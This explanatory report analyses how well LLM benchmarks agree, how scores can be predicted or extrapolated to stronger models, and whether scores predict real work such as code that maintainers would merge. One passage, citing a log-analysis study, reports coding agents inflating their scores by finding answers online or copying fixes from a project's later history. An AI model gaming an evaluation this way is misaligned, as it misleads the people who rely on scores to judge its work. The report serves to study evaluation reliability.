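1. Adjust every benchmark for release date, fit a factor model to the remainders, and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
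2. Predict the new benchmark from the others, and check whether several factors do it better than one average for models left out of the fitting.

A benchmark that passes both tests measures something new. If it passes only the second, it shares some structure with existing benchmarks beyond their average. If it passes neither, it mostly measures general progress. Because the second test needs related benchmarks to predict from, a benchmark for an entirely new skill needs an outside criterion instead. The protocol uses whatever models a leaderboard contains, so a benchmark could pass both tests and still fail to separate the top three models.

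Zhu's panel covers a much wider range of models than a buyer's shortlist. A larger sample of 409 configurations from the same leaderboard splits into an older group with an average Intelligence Index of 13.7 and a newer group with an average of 37.1. The panel's 96 entries include small open models and models with reasoning switched off. Date adjustment doesn't remove those differences, because developers release small and large models in the same month. If date-adjusted scores were spread half as widely on a shortlist as in the panel, the estimated correlation would fall from 0.65 to 0.39 under the formula for direct selection. Two benchmarks would then rank a random pair of models in the same order only about 63% of the time.

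### Removing model size instead

Before Zhu, Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. The models had from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each part, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of score against parameter count and subtracted it from the scores. The average rank correlation between parts fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative.

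Adjusting for size and adjusting for date therefore appear to have similar effects, and both leave a moderate correlation. The two studies can't be compared exactly, because Kearns looked at parts of a single benchmark that share a format, and because parameter count is a crude measure of scale, explaining between 12% and 52% of the variation in each part. Zhu used release date because developers of frontier models mostly don't publish parameter counts.

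Kearns also reports that a factor accounting for 72% of the shared variation gives way to two large factors, with 41% and 36%, in a statistical model that includes size and uses an S-shaped relation between ability and score. The S-shaped version without size produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the change of scale broke up the dominant factor and including size made little difference. The split is therefore not evidence that the general factor merely reflected size. In Zhu's data, a similar change of scale had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. The fall in the average correlation is better evidence about size than the number of factors is.

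### The same benchmarks for all models and for the best ones

A direct answer to the buyer's question would compare the same set of benchmarks across a full panel of models and then across only the panel's top models. Neither adjustment makes that comparison.

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) measured how well benchmarks in use up to January 2024 agreed on random sets of models and on equally large sets of models adjacent in rank. Agreement was lower on the adjacent sets, and the difference was greatest when the sets were small. Different benchmarks almost never put the top three models in the same order. Kendall's tau between Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were chosen. Perlitz and colleagues advise using at least ten models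 and reporting agreement separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbours in the ranking.

More recent figures come from Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, a different author from the Wang who measured noise in evaluations. The study calculates an effective number of dimensions, d, for a set of k benchmarks. It equals 1 if all the benchmarks correlate perfectly and k if they are unrelated. It can also be converted into a typical correlation (the root mean square, which ignores signs):

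typical r = √[(k/d − 1) / (k − 1)]

Wang calls the top half of each panel, by average score, its competitive frontier. Choosing models by their average score lowers correlations more than choosing them by one benchmark, for the reason behind Berkson's paradox. If all k benchmarks correlate equally at r and scores follow a bell curve, the formula given earlier for two benchmarks extends to

restricted r = (r − h) / (1 − h), where h = (1 − u²)[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

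The restriction ratio u of the average score is 0.60 for the top half and 0.41 for the top tenth. The table shows Wang's results as typical correlations, next to the correlations expected from selection alone.

| Panel | Benchmarks | Models, all and top | All models | Top models | Expected from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, top half | 6 | 458 and 229 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
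| Extended version, top half | 12 | 295 and 148 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| LiveBench, top half | 7 | 37 and 19 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, top tenth | 6 | 4,576 and about 458 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The correlation falls substantially among the top models in every row, but never much further than selection predicts. The narrow range is enough to explain the drop, so these data are no evidence that the benchmarks measure something different in stronger models. The expected figures are rough, because real benchmarks don't all correlate equally. The LiveBench figure for top models is especially weak evidence, since a correlation of about 0.24 would be typical with 19 models even if the benchmarks were unrelated.

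Wang also tested how stable the top places are by randomly splitting the extended version's twelve benchmarks into two sets of six, 500 times. In 92% of the splits, the model that led on one set did not lead on the other, and on average 2.83 of the top five models differed between the two sets. Many near-ties are inevitable among 148 models with such close scores, and a shortlist with a clear leader would be more stable.

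In one of Wang's panels, correlations did not fall when only frontier models were compared. The panel covers 31 benchmarks from Epoch AI and 49 models, all fairly advanced. The typical correlation was 0.33 across the whole panel and 0.38 in the frontier group, a difference that could be due to chance. The low overall figure may reflect the models' narrower range or how the analysis handled Epoch AI's many missing scores. Individual pairs of benchmarks can also stay strongly correlated within smaller groups of models. Sha and Zhao found that BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, correlated at 0.88 or more in all seven subgroups they tried, including models with at least 30 billion parameters.

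Most of the models in these panels are small and open, and none of these studies reports a correlation both for a full panel and for only the five or ten leading commercial models. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) comes closest. It examined recent models within three places of each other on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. The more benchmarks it combined, the better the combination predicted the order of such models on a benchmark it had left out. The study also checked whether a nearly saturated test ranks models consistently. On MathArena, a set of competition mathematics problems, it took pairs of models that both scored at least 95% on half of the responses and differed by one correct answer. In 8 of 32 cases, the other half reversed the order.

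### What remains beside the general factor

If the general factor explains less among the leaders, the remaining differences between them matter more. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a pattern in these differences using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation, in descending order. The first component captured about half of the variation. It gave every listed benchmark a positive weight, from 0.19 to 0.30 for those that matter most, so it is close to a plain average.

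The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to agent benchmarks such as The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work, and OSWorld (0.35), which tests computer use. It gave negative weights to a video benchmark (−0.35) and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26), a set of research-level math problems. The five models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Epoch AI therefore named it "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's deliberate focus on agents and coding.

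These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a developer's priorities can change. The method also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may strengthen or blur such a pattern. But a model's origin also matters among the mostly small, open models in *AI Cartography*. Who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did. The submitter partly stands in for differences in training that the leaderboard doesn't record. Hardy and colleagues also compared six possible structures for the scores, and a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark gave the best predictions.

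Tests of the same skill can also disagree once general capability is removed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks models to forecast events in simulated worlds, such as the city-building game Micropolis. One of its Micropolis scores correlated at 0.38 with ForecastBench, an established test of forecasting real events, but at 0.12 after the study removed the part of both scores that the ECI predicts. With 17 models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. ForecastBench may also be unusual among forecasting benchmarks, because two others correlated at 0.86 with each other but at 0.77 and 0.60 with ForecastBench.

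Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension is so dominant. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents had not produced equally exceptional results in advanced mathematics.

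If the deep explanation is right, a model that leads on several benchmarks will probably also lead on a buyer's own unusual task, but under the contingent explanation it will lead only if its developer worked on something similar. Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores on a benchmark of an unusual skill still follow general capability. However, outsiders don't know which skills are unusual for a model, because developers keep their training data secret.

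### Giving every model the same preparation

Another way to investigate is to prepare all models equally. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), with 24 benchmarks and 61 open models from six families. They first ranked the models as released. Then, for each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on practice examples from that benchmark before testing it, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

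For the models as released, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put 76% of pairs of models in the same order on average. Zhang and colleagues describe this as strong disagreement, while Epoch AI treats a median Spearman's rho of 0.73 as high agreement. The two results are nearly the same, because tau is usually lower than rho, and a tau of 0.52 corresponds to a rho of about 0.71 for scores that follow a bell curve. Benchmarks of the same skill agreed only slightly more, with a tau of 0.55 for the two mathematics tests, and rankings also conflicted when the comparison included only models from one family.

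After fine-tuning, the average tau rose to 0.76, meaning that two benchmarks ranked 88% of pairs of models the same way on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average tau rose to 0.84 for the mathematics tests. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that had been an outlier, the average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The first principal component explained 86% of the variation, up from 70%, and 93% among the Qwen models alone. Random noise explains little of the original disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues counted statistically insignificant differences as ties, the average tau was 0.58 before fine-tuning and 0.77 after it.

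Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from how well each model's earlier training prepared it for each test. These differences can arise without cheating, since one developer may train on many exam-style questions because its customers ask them, while another may concentrate on conversation. Fine-tuning also teaches every model the expected answer format, so some of the improvement may come from fewer formatting errors rather than greater skill.

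Another result suggests that fine-tuning revealed an order that already existed. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, ranking them by perplexity before any fine-tuning gave much the same order as the benchmarks did afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average was 0.51. Such training improves benchmark scores but tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

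The study supports parts of both of Epoch AI's explanations. Equally prepared models differed mostly along one dimension, as they would in a deep world. But the released models' scores depended heavily on preparation for particular tasks, as they would in a contingent world. However, the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the first component closely followed training compute. Much of the agreement after fine-tuning could therefore come from large models beating small ones, even among the Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The experiment doesn't show whether equal preparation would also make benchmarks agree on models of similar size and age.

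This experiment is hard to repeat on the leading commercial models, because some providers restrict fine-tuning and many newer benchmarks have no practice examples. If preparation matters as much for those models, it could explain much of the difference between their scores, since they differ less in general capability. A lead on one well-known benchmark may then reflect preparation for that kind of task. The lead is still useful to a company that has similar tasks and will use the model as supplied. A company that plans to fine-tune the model on its own data has less reason to rely on the lead, because fine-tuning may remove it.

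## Predicting the scores of a newer, stronger model

Because benchmarks correlate, a model's scores on some benchmarks help predict its scores on others. How much they help depends on whether similarly strong models have already been tested. Suppose 50 models have scored between 20% and 70% on a benchmark. An evaluator can estimate the score of another model of similar strength by interpolating from their results. For a model stronger than all 50, the evaluator has to extrapolate, which means assuming that a relation found among weaker models continues to hold.

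*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* mainly addresses the easier problem, but someone assessing a new leading model usually faces the harder one. The paper treats disagreement among its predictors as one sign that an estimate may be unreliable.

### Estimating a score from 50 questions

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how much harder it is to predict the scores of newer, stronger models. They compared 11 methods for estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to just 50 questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with between 277 and 50,000 questions and question-by-question results for more than 80 models. The methods could learn from the full results of some of these models, called source models, and had to estimate the scores of the rest, called targets.

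The first test used a random three-quarters of the models as sources and the rest as targets. The second used the weakest half as sources and the strongest 30% as targets. The table shows the average error in percentage points over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
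| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| The same, keeping the best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Lasso, a regression that picks its own questions | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Joint optimisation of questions and regression | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Typical questions, weighted by cluster size | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Typical questions with regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
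| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Item response theory with weighted clusters | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

A simple regression, fitted on the source models, predicts the full score from answers to the sampled questions. Among similar models, its error was 37% lower than that of the plain average. Most methods that chose their questions carefully did worse, so learning how the answers relate to the full score mattered more than finding the right questions.

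When the targets were stronger, the same regression had about three times the error of the plain average. Asking four times as many questions reduced the regression's error only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, but more than halved the plain average's error. The regression's error therefore came from bias rather than noise. The pattern it had learned from weak models was wrong for strong ones, and more answers from the strong models couldn't correct it. The plain average uses no data from other models, so it was about as accurate in both tests.

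Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also measured how often a target model got the same questions right and wrong as the source models, beyond what chance would produce. For almost every method except the plain average, prediction errors tended to be larger when the target was less similar to the sources.

The results come from older language benchmarks and ImageNet, so the target models are stronger than the rest of the panel but include none of today's leading models. The second test also excludes the fifth of the models that fall between the source and target groups. Prediction errors would probably be smaller for a new model that only slightly outperforms its predecessors, since the ImageNet predictions became less accurate as the targets moved further beyond the source models' range.

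### A correction that still works for stronger models

Only augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which Zhang, Dorner and Hardt adapted from other areas of statistics, beat the plain average in both tests. It starts from the model's average on a random sample and corrects for the sample being unusually easy or hard:

estimate = sample average + (1 − n/N) × (P_rest − P_sample)

n is the number of sampled questions, and N is the number in the whole benchmark. A regression predicts the new model's result on each question from the source models' results on that question. P_sample is the average prediction for the sampled questions, and P_rest is the average for the others.

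Suppose a model answers 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 70% right. The regression predicts 66% for those 50 questions and 62% for the other 950, so those 50 are probably about four points easier than the rest. The estimate for all 1,000 is 70 + 0.95 × (62 − 66), or 66.2%. If the regression underestimated the model by ten points on every question, both predictions would fall equally and the estimate would not change. This is why the method works better on stronger models than ordinary regression does.

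The gain depends on how well the predictions track which questions the new model gets right. If their correlation with the actual results is ρ, the variance of the estimate falls by up to a fraction ρ²/(1 + n/N). On a long benchmark, a correlation of 0.7 would reduce the typical error by up to 29%, and 0.5 by up to 13%. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured average reductions of 30% for similar models and 13% for stronger ones. With 200 questions, the reduction for stronger models fell to 2%.

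For stronger models, doubling the number of questions helps more than using AIPW. A plain average over 100 random questions had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW on 50. The paper also states that doubling the random sample beats every other method even among similar models, but its own averages don't support this. For similar models, the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, while the plain average had 3.3 with 100.

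*HoloCosm* (2026) simplifies the correction by using the source models' average result on each question instead of a regression. All new models tested on the same questions then get the same adjustment, so the correction improves their estimated scores but can't change their ranking.

### From the capability index to METR's time horizon

A forecaster can also use a model's results on many benchmarks to predict a measure that is slow or expensive to obtain. METR's time horizon is a natural target because the work of evaluating one model takes one to two weeks or more, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

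Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried this with the method behind Epoch AI's capability index. They took the models with a known time horizon, fitted a line to a random 60% of them and used the other 40% to check it. The result was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65 on the paper's scale, should have a time horizon of about three hours. METR's estimate is 2 hours 17 minutes. In the overall fit, capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85).

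Most single benchmarks did worse than the combined measure. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had negative values, meaning that predicting the average for every model would have been more accurate. Six benchmarks beat the combined measure, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but each had at most 13 models, and FrontierMath had only about ten. Ho and colleagues say this is about half the number available for the combined measure, which implies that the combined measure had roughly 26 models in total and only about ten in the 40% held back.

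The models were split at random, not by date, so the line could be fitted to models as strong as those used to check it. The test therefore measured interpolation, whichever leading models it included. The wide range of models also improves the fit. By the formula for direct selection, an R² of 0.85 would fall to about 0.34 in a group whose capabilities have 0.3 times the standard deviation.

Forecasts for new models are a harder test. According to Mordi, Epoch AI used its index to predict time horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models in late 2025. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* gives GPT-5.2's measured time horizon as 394 minutes (6.6 hours), nearly twice the forecast. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that affected its measurements, so that figure may have changed. The measurements are also imprecise.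 In METR (2026), the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the estimate, even after METR doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more.

Time horizons predicted for stronger models can be too long to check with METR's current tasks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, an analysis by a statistical consultant, predicted time horizons from index values that Anthropic had published for its own models. The fit to past time horizons had an R² above 0.99, and it predicted 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's longest task at the time took 30 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The consultant also predicted the length of task at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. These predictions were 2.6 hours for Opus 4.7 and 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview,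 which METR's tasks can still measure.

### Fitting on older models and testing on newer ones

Splitting models by date comes closer to real forecasting. Recent work of this kind builds on observational scaling laws, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced in 2024. These laws relate computing power to performance across models that many developers have already trained, whereas conventional scaling laws come from training a series of models under controlled conditions.

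Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a team led by a different Zhang, used this approach to estimate the best score that developers can reliably reach with a given amount of computing. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped boundary that 98% of models with that amount of pre-training computation should not exceed:

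boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + exp[−(a + βz)])

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations in pre-training, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, L is its height, and a and β set its position and steepness. They used the 98th percentile instead of the single best score, which can be a fluke. One small model built on Llama 3.2 scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%.

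Researchers divided open models into four periods, from before July 2024 to March 2025. For each period, they estimated a boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of computing power should score at or below, and tested it on the next period's models. On four benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models at or below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%. A boundary set far too high would also meet that standard, because it would cover 100% of models and miss by only two points. A second measure, which also penalises a boundary for being too high, was stable on the same four benchmarks. Across all six benchmarks, the average coverage error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat boundary that ignored computing power.

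The boundary failed most clearly on difficult mathematics problems, where newer models exceeded it more often than intended. In a related analysis by model size, the score attainable by a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on these problems between the start and end of the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A forecast that assumed a fixed relation between size and score would have been far too low on both.

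None of these test sets included the leading commercial models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted a boundary to commercial models on GPQA Diamond, but only to check that the S-shape suited them, and did not use it to forecast later releases. They also restricted each test to amounts of training compute found in both periods, so the tests covered newer models but none trained with more compute than any earlier model.

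A second 2026 study, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, uses "extrapolation" differently, to mean predicting models' scores on tasks from which the method has seen none of their answers. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions in 163 tasks. Their method extends item response theory to several abilities and chooses each new question based on the model's earlier answers. After 16 questions, it predicted scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error of less than seven percentage points. Taking into account how much text each question required models to process cut the total needed to reach that accuracy by 85%, from 141,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to 22,000.

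This method gives a rough picture of a model cheaply, but Krumdick and colleagues chose their ten test models at random, so it could learn from models as strong as the ones it was tested on. They included large commercial models but left reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, out of the main analysis. Since the leading models are now reasoning models, a buyer can infer little about them from the seven-point error. That error is also larger than many of the gaps between models on a shortlist.

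### The trend and the order

The leading group's progress is easier to forecast than any one model's rank within it. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index, which uses a different scale, has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If five points still correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, as they did when the index launched, the time horizon should double about every four months.

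Such trends can change. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, a date they chose as a difficult case, would have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because reasoning models spread so quickly. Changes are also hard to detect early. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases where the pace hadn't changed. Uncertainty also grows quickly over longer periods. Their forecast for October 2028 was a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30.

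The order within the group depends on much smaller differences. In Ho and colleagues' data, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. By their formula, a gap of 0.2 units corresponds to a factor of two in time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of METR's interval is more than double the estimate. Even the index values of released models are uncertain by a similar amount. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to half a year of progress. Epoch AI also notes that a model's value may change when new models and benchmarks are added, even if its own benchmark scores haven't changed.

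Differences between developers, such as the "Claudiness" pattern, also make forecasts for individual models less accurate. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Ho and colleagues found that Gemini models tended to beat their predicted scores, while several Claude models fell short. More information about computing power wouldn't necessarily help. Zhang, Jin and colleagues summarised their six benchmarks with three components that together accounted for about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with computing power.

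A company planning its budget can therefore reasonably expect next year's leading models to score well above this year's, and can roughly estimate by how much. None of these studies shows that the company could forecast which of several models released in the same month will score highest on a particular benchmark. To find that out, it needs to run the models, and even a modest random sample of the benchmark's questions is safer than a prediction learned from weaker models.

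## Whether capability scores predict work outside the benchmark

A buyer may want a benchmark score to predict which model is better, or how much of a model's work will be good enough to use. Scores can rank models correctly without matching the share of their work that is usable. Suppose three models score 80, 70 and 60% on a benchmark, and a client accepts 40, 35 and 30% of their work. The ranking is correct, but every score is twice the acceptance rate. If the client had instead accepted 60, 70 and 80%, the average score would match the average acceptance rate, but the ranking would be reversed. A correlation between scores and acceptance rates would reveal only the ranking error, because halving every acceptance rate doesn't change the correlation.

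A company needs to know how well a model performs when deciding whether to use AI for a job or how many people should check the results, but only how models rank when choosing among them. Researchers have compared benchmark scores with results on hidden tasks of the same kind, results on other sets of tasks, experts' judgements, and results on paid projects. Each of these is further from the original benchmark than the one before.

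### Hidden tasks of the same kind

A 2025 competition tested AI agents on the maintenance of industrial equipment such as chillers. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered but only about 24 produced an entry that scored any points. Every entry ran on the same language model, Llama-3-70B, so the competition ranked the teams' instructions and software around the model rather than base models.

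In the planning track, teams improved how the agent divided a job into steps. In the execution track, they improved the software that carried out a fixed plan. Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios involving new types of equipment.

| Track | Teams | Average public score | Average hidden score | Rank correlation |
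|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 54.0% | 42.7% | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | 54.6% | 53.2% | −0.13 |

In planning, the entries partly kept their ranking, but scores fell by 11.3 points. Some of that fall probably comes from how the organisers chose the entries, since the best of many attempts tends to be one that was lucky on the public scenarios. In execution, scores stayed at about the same level, but the earlier ranking no longer predicted which entries did better.

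Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance at all, but 13 teams are too few to support so strong a conclusion. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by an overlapping team, gives an interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the result only suggestive. With 11 scenarios, a score near 50% has a standard error of 15 percentage points. The public leader in execution fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, a loss of three scenarios, or about 1.3 standard errors of the difference. Because all the systems shared one model, the real differences between them may also have been small. The result is a good reason to distrust a leaderboard with 11 tasks, but it is weak evidence about larger benchmarks or different models.

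The final ranking was also sensitive to how the scores were combined. One component should have counted for 10% of each track's score, but it had almost no effect because the organisers recorded it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams. The official winner came first in only 44% of 80 combinations of weights and scales.

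*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes that benchmark designers rank agents partly by how well their positions carry over to new conditions. It suggests testing them on a type of equipment left out of the original ranking, and on the original requests with new wording, renamed machines or added irrelevant details. It treats a rank correlation below 0.85 as support for its concern that rankings may not carry over. But measurement error alone could produce a figure that low. If both rankings have a reliability of 0.7, the expected correlation is about 0.7 even when the agents' real abilities carry over perfectly.

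A larger study, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), found a much more stable ranking of agents. It used eight agent benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations to test whether a subset of tasks could predict results on the whole benchmark. With the best way of choosing tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, even for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds or later submission dates. Predictions of the scores themselves were less robust, with an R² of 0.90 in the easiest test, 0.65 for unfamiliar scaffolds and 0.54 when Ndzomga split the agents at random.

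These rank correlations are somewhat inflated, because the selected tasks also count towards the full score. Ndzomga's main method kept between 30 and 56% of the tasks. Even if success on one task were unrelated to success on another, a subset of that size would correlate with the full score at roughly 0.55 to 0.75. The observed correlations are well above that, so the ranking reflects real differences between these agents, though the agents varied much more than the models on a shortlist.

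### Other sets of tasks

Benchmark rankings agree less reliably when the tasks differ. According to *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Bandel and colleagues (2026) found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six agent benchmarks, and concluded that current agents suit particular kinds of task and don't generalise robustly. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.32 would put a random pair of agents in the same order 61% of the time, and two with a correlation of 0.85 would do so 83% of the time. A buyer who knows only that an agent did well on some agent benchmark therefore can't tell how well that result predicts its performance on a different job.

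Part of the disagreement can come from the scoring rule. GSO and SWE-fficiency both test whether coding agents can make software run faster. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.45 between the two benchmarks across the eight agent submissions that appear on both. GSO counts how often an agent matches a reference solution, while SWE-fficiency takes a harmonic mean, which a few poor results can pull down sharply.

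When the study rescored the SWE-fficiency results by a rule like GSO's, the correlation rose to 0.76, and the number of pairs of submissions ranked in opposite orders fell from nine to six out of 28. But rescoring the GSO results by SWE-fficiency's rule gave a correlation of only 0.24 with the official SWE-fficiency ranking. Eight submissions are too few to measure any of these correlations well, but the rescoring shows that changing the scoring rule alone can change a ranking. A pass rate suits a company that rejects any code slower than an expert's, while a company that benefits from every improvement needs a rule that gives partial credit.

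### Code that maintainers would accept

The tests in a coding benchmark check whether a program works, while the people who maintain a project also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues (2026) that maintainers would not merge half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass. In that METR study, four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents, covering 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, without being told where each change came from.

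Maintainers can disagree even about good code, so they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. The study therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Some of the rejected changes had poor code quality, while others broke something else in the project or didn't fix the original problem.

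The benchmark scores were clearly inaccurate as a measure of the models' absolute performance. The table can help check whether they still ranked the models correctly. It lists the number of each model's passing changes that maintainers reviewed, and the model's time horizon under each grading method.

| Model | Passing changes reviewed | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
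|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is first on both measures, but GPT-5 drops from second to joint last, and the rank correlation between the two time horizons is only about 0.46. The study found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which would explain its drop. However, the time horizons are unstable because they are longer than most SWE-bench tasks, and the study treats only the difference in level as robust. The top three models were within three passing changes of each other, so the automated tests had not established an order among them.

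Evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Merge rates improved by 9.6 points a year less than benchmark scores (standard error 5.5). Among models that led at their release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The agents also had one attempt at each task, while a human developer would usually get comments and revise the code. The results therefore apply to unrevised work from models released up to late 2025. A company whose engineers send code back for changes might end up using much more of the agents' code.

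### When an error in level changes the order

If every model's score is too high by the same amount, the models are still ranked correctly. The ranking changes when the error differs between two models by more than their scores do. Suppose model X passes the tests on 66% of tasks and maintainers would merge half of those solutions, while model Y passes on 64% and they would merge 55%. Maintainers would then accept solutions to 33% of the tasks from X and 35% from Y, so the lower-scoring model is more useful. An error too small to change the order of two models 20 points apart can reverse the order of two leading models with close scores.

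Kirgis and colleagues collected examples of such errors by reading step-by-step logs of what agents did. Some agents found the answers online or copied a fix from a project's later history, which made their scores too high. Missing tools and faulty grading made other scores too low. For example, overly strict grading on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. Time limits can also favour a slightly more efficient model, even if a customer wouldn't mind waiting.

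Their own study of τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer service test, found that faulty and ambiguous tasks made the benchmark understate by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeeded on all five attempts at a task. That error is large, but it is unlikely to change the agents' ranking unless the faulty tasks affected some agents more than others. Agents with the same score can also differ in how much harm their failures do. One coding agent may fail because of a small syntax error, while another fails by deleting a whole branch of a project. A pass rate counts these failures equally, though an employer would consider the second much worse.

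### Professional work across occupations

GDPval applies expert judgement to work beyond software. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, and experts compare a model's work with a human's without knowing which is which, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces another benchmark of professional work. The version in Zhu's data instead compares models with each other and turns the results into Elo ratings, which are higher for models whose work judges prefer more often. These ratings rank the models but don't show whether their work is good enough to use, because judges can prefer one of two pieces of work even when neither is.

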